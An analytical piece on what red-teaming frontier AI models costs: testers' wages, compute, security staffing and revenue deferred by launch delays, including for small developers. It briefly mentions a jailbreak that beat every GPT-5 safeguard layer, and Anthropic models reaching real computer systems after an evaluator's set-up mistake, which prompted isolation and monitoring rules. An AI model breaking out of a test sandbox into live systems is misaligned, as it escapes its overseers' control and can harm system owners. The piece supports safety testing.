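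The computing for automated attacks may cost about as much as the human testers. OpenAI reported 200,000 GPU-hours for part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra, which would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the H100 prices above. This estimate is probably too high for the part OpenAI measured, because the hours are in equivalents of the A100, an older chip that usually rents for less. But the estimate excludes the computing that the attacking programs used.

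### Security work

Anthropic says it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during a companywide push, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. At 40 hours a week each, they would have worked 6,000 hours a week, more than the lower total for all of GPT-5's outside red teaming. The higher total equals only a week and a half of their work.

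It is unclear how long the engineers stayed on this work, but four weeks would total 24,000 hours. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so the 150 engineers were about 3% of the company. At OpenAI's average salary and benefits, they would cost about $1.25 million a week excluding shares, close to the top of the estimate for GPT-5's testers.

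The two kinds of work are not interchangeable. A product engineer who tightens access to customer data protects every model the company runs, but that work does not test whether a new model will help someone make a weapon. Still, the comparison shows how much labour a large developer can redirect when its managers consider something urgent.

Security also makes outside testing more expensive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which its models got into real computer systems after a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up. Anthropic now requires organisations that test unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards to isolate the models from the internet by default, check the isolation before every evaluation, and monitor the models continuously.

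### What a week's delay costs

Testing can cost a developer far more in delayed sales than in wages. OpenAI's annual rate of revenue was $20 billion at the end of 2025. If a new model added 5% to that, it would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, and each week of delay would defer about $19 million. The 5% is an assumption, and the weekly figure changes in proportion to it.

| Revenue used | Yearly rate | Release adds 1% | Release adds 5% | Release adds 20% |
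|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025 | $12 billion | $2 million | $12 million | $46 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | $4 million | $19 million | $77 million |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $33 billion | $6 million | $31 million | $125 million |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $67 billion | $13 million | $65 million | $258 million |

The Anthropic rows use revenue of $16.3 billion for the half-year, from *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, and $16.8 billion for the quarter, from Mowshowitz.

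OpenAI's growth gives only a loose upper limit on the percentage a release adds to revenue. Its monthly revenue rose from just over $1 billion in July 2025 to about $1.7 billion in December, and GPT-5 was its main model for four months of that period. If GPT-5 had caused all of this growth, it would have added about 70%. But revenue was already rising quickly before GPT-5 came out, and would presumably have kept rising for a while without it.

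Deferred revenue also overstates the loss, because serving customers costs money. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI kept about 30% of its revenue after paying for the computing, with a range of 25% to 45%. A week's delay that defers $19 million of revenue would then defer about $6 million of gross profit, with a range of $5 million to $9 million. This is still several times the testers' pay.

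Whether the company later recovers the revenue lost to a delay depends on when it releases the next model. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only about 18 weeks before GPT-5.2 replaced it. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5 a week late and its successor on time, it would have permanently lost that week's extra revenue. Customers may also move to a competitor during a delay and not come back. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months.

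Testing doesn't have to delay a launch, because the developer's staff can prepare servers, documentation, prices and customer support while outsiders attack the model. It causes a delay only if testing and repairs take longer than this other work. If they take 30 days and the other work takes 28, the two-day delay costs about $5.5 million at $19 million a week.

When a launch is delayed after a serious finding, the cause is the flaw itself, which the developer would have had to deal with after launch if testers hadn't found it first. Charging the whole delay to the red-teaming budget would make the most useful campaigns look the most expensive.

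### The argument that red teaming is cheap

One argument from these ratios is that large developers should buy much more outside testing, because it costs them almost nothing compared with the rest of a launch and one missed flaw could do great harm. Ten times the labour used to red-team GPT-5 would be 50,000 hours and cost $5 million to $15 million, at most 0.3% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before launch.

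A company that spends billions on a model cannot plausibly say that it was unable to afford another thousand hours of red-teaming at $300 an hour. But whether those hours are worth buying depends on how much harm they would prevent, which can't be inferred from the size of OpenAI's research budget.

Suppose another 5,000 hours of testing cost $1.5 million, and a flaw missed before launch would force the developer to withdraw the model for a week, at a loss of $19 million. The extra testing would pay for itself if it had at least an 8% chance of preventing the withdrawal. This calculation includes only the developer's own losses. If the flaw helped someone carry out an attack, most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. A developer that considers only its own money will therefore tend to buy too little testing, even when it is cheap.

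Extra hours may find little, since testers with similar methods mostly repeat each other's discoveries. This is a good reason not to hire 4,000 more people like the first 400, but a weaker argument against hiring people with different skills or giving them better access. After thousands of hours of testing on GPT-5, the British institute's team still found a jailbreak that got past every layer, so skilled testers evidently still had serious flaws to find.

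Such testers are scarce. If OpenAI had wanted ten times as many hours from the 19 biologists who looked for jailbreaks in GPT-5, each would have had to work 200 hours, or five weeks full time, and many probably have other jobs.

Money can relieve part of this shortage. At $1,000 an hour, 5,000 hours would still cost only 0.1% of the $5 billion, and some experts who are unavailable at $100 would find the time. A developer could also keep 40 specialists on retainer at $200,000 each, or $8 million a year in total. But higher pay mostly moves existing experts from one employer to another, at least for the first few years. If several developers bid for the same virologists, hourly rates will rise faster than the amount of testing, and public laboratories may lose staff they need.

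The developer may run out of staff time sooner. At the biologists' rate of about one report every eight hours, 50,000 hours would produce some 6,000 reports. If each took two hours to judge, 20 full-time reviewers would need four months to finish. The reviewers would need to understand both the subject and the company's rules, and many would otherwise be building the safeguards.

Extra time before launch is even harder to obtain. At $300 an hour, all 50,000 hours would cost $15 million, less than a one-week delay would cost under the 5% assumption, so a developer would hire more testers if that finished the work a week sooner. More testers can speed up the search for flaws, because 40 people can search at once, but they can't speed up a repair that engineers must finish before anyone can test it. Testing periods had already become short by 2025.

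Competitive pressure to launch also affects how developers build models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI limited how far it developed GPT-5 partly because competitors left it too little time. A company that cuts its own research short to meet a launch date is unlikely to delay the launch for more red teaming just because testers are cheap to hire.

The argument that red-teaming is cheap is therefore strongest for testing that doesn't need time in the last few weeks before release. Developers could pay testers to attack safeguards months before the model that will use them is ready, and hire more reviewers at the same time. At OpenAI's average salary and benefits, 20 reviewers would cost $8.7 million a year, not counting shares. This is more than the cost of the 5,000 hours of outside labour, but still a very small part of the company's spending.

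### Smaller developers

Red-teaming costs more relative to computing for small companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, had to disclose their spending. In one year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. The same 5,000 hours of testing, at $0.5 million to $1.5 million, would cost MiniMax about $3.50 to $11 for every $1,000 of that spending, and Z.ai about $2.30 to $7. The figure for OpenAI in 2025 is 6 to 17 cents, so the relative cost is roughly 40 to 60 times as high for the two smaller companies.

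The cost of red-teaming is even larger relative to these companies' payrolls. Epoch AI gives MiniMax's staff costs as $48 million for the first nine months of 2025. One campaign on the scale of GPT-5's would add 1% to 3% to that, and a company that releases several models a year might need more than one.

Delay, however, costs a small developer little. MiniMax earned $53 million in those nine months, or about $71 million a year. If a release added 5% to that revenue, a week's delay would defer only about $68,000. The labour for a GPT-5-sized campaign would therefore cost MiniMax the same as 7 to 22 weeks of delay, compared with about 4 to 13 hours for OpenAI at the end of 2025. A small developer that wants to test thoroughly on a tight budget would do better to use fewer testers for longer.

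A company of MiniMax's size may not need 5,000 hours of red-teaming, because it probably has fewer products and can use tests that others have published. But if its model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger doesn't depend on the company's revenue. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a full campaign in one domain costs about $135,500 including set-up, or about 0.3% of MiniMax's staff costs for the nine months. Such a company could therefore pay for expert testing of the one or two dangers it worries about most.
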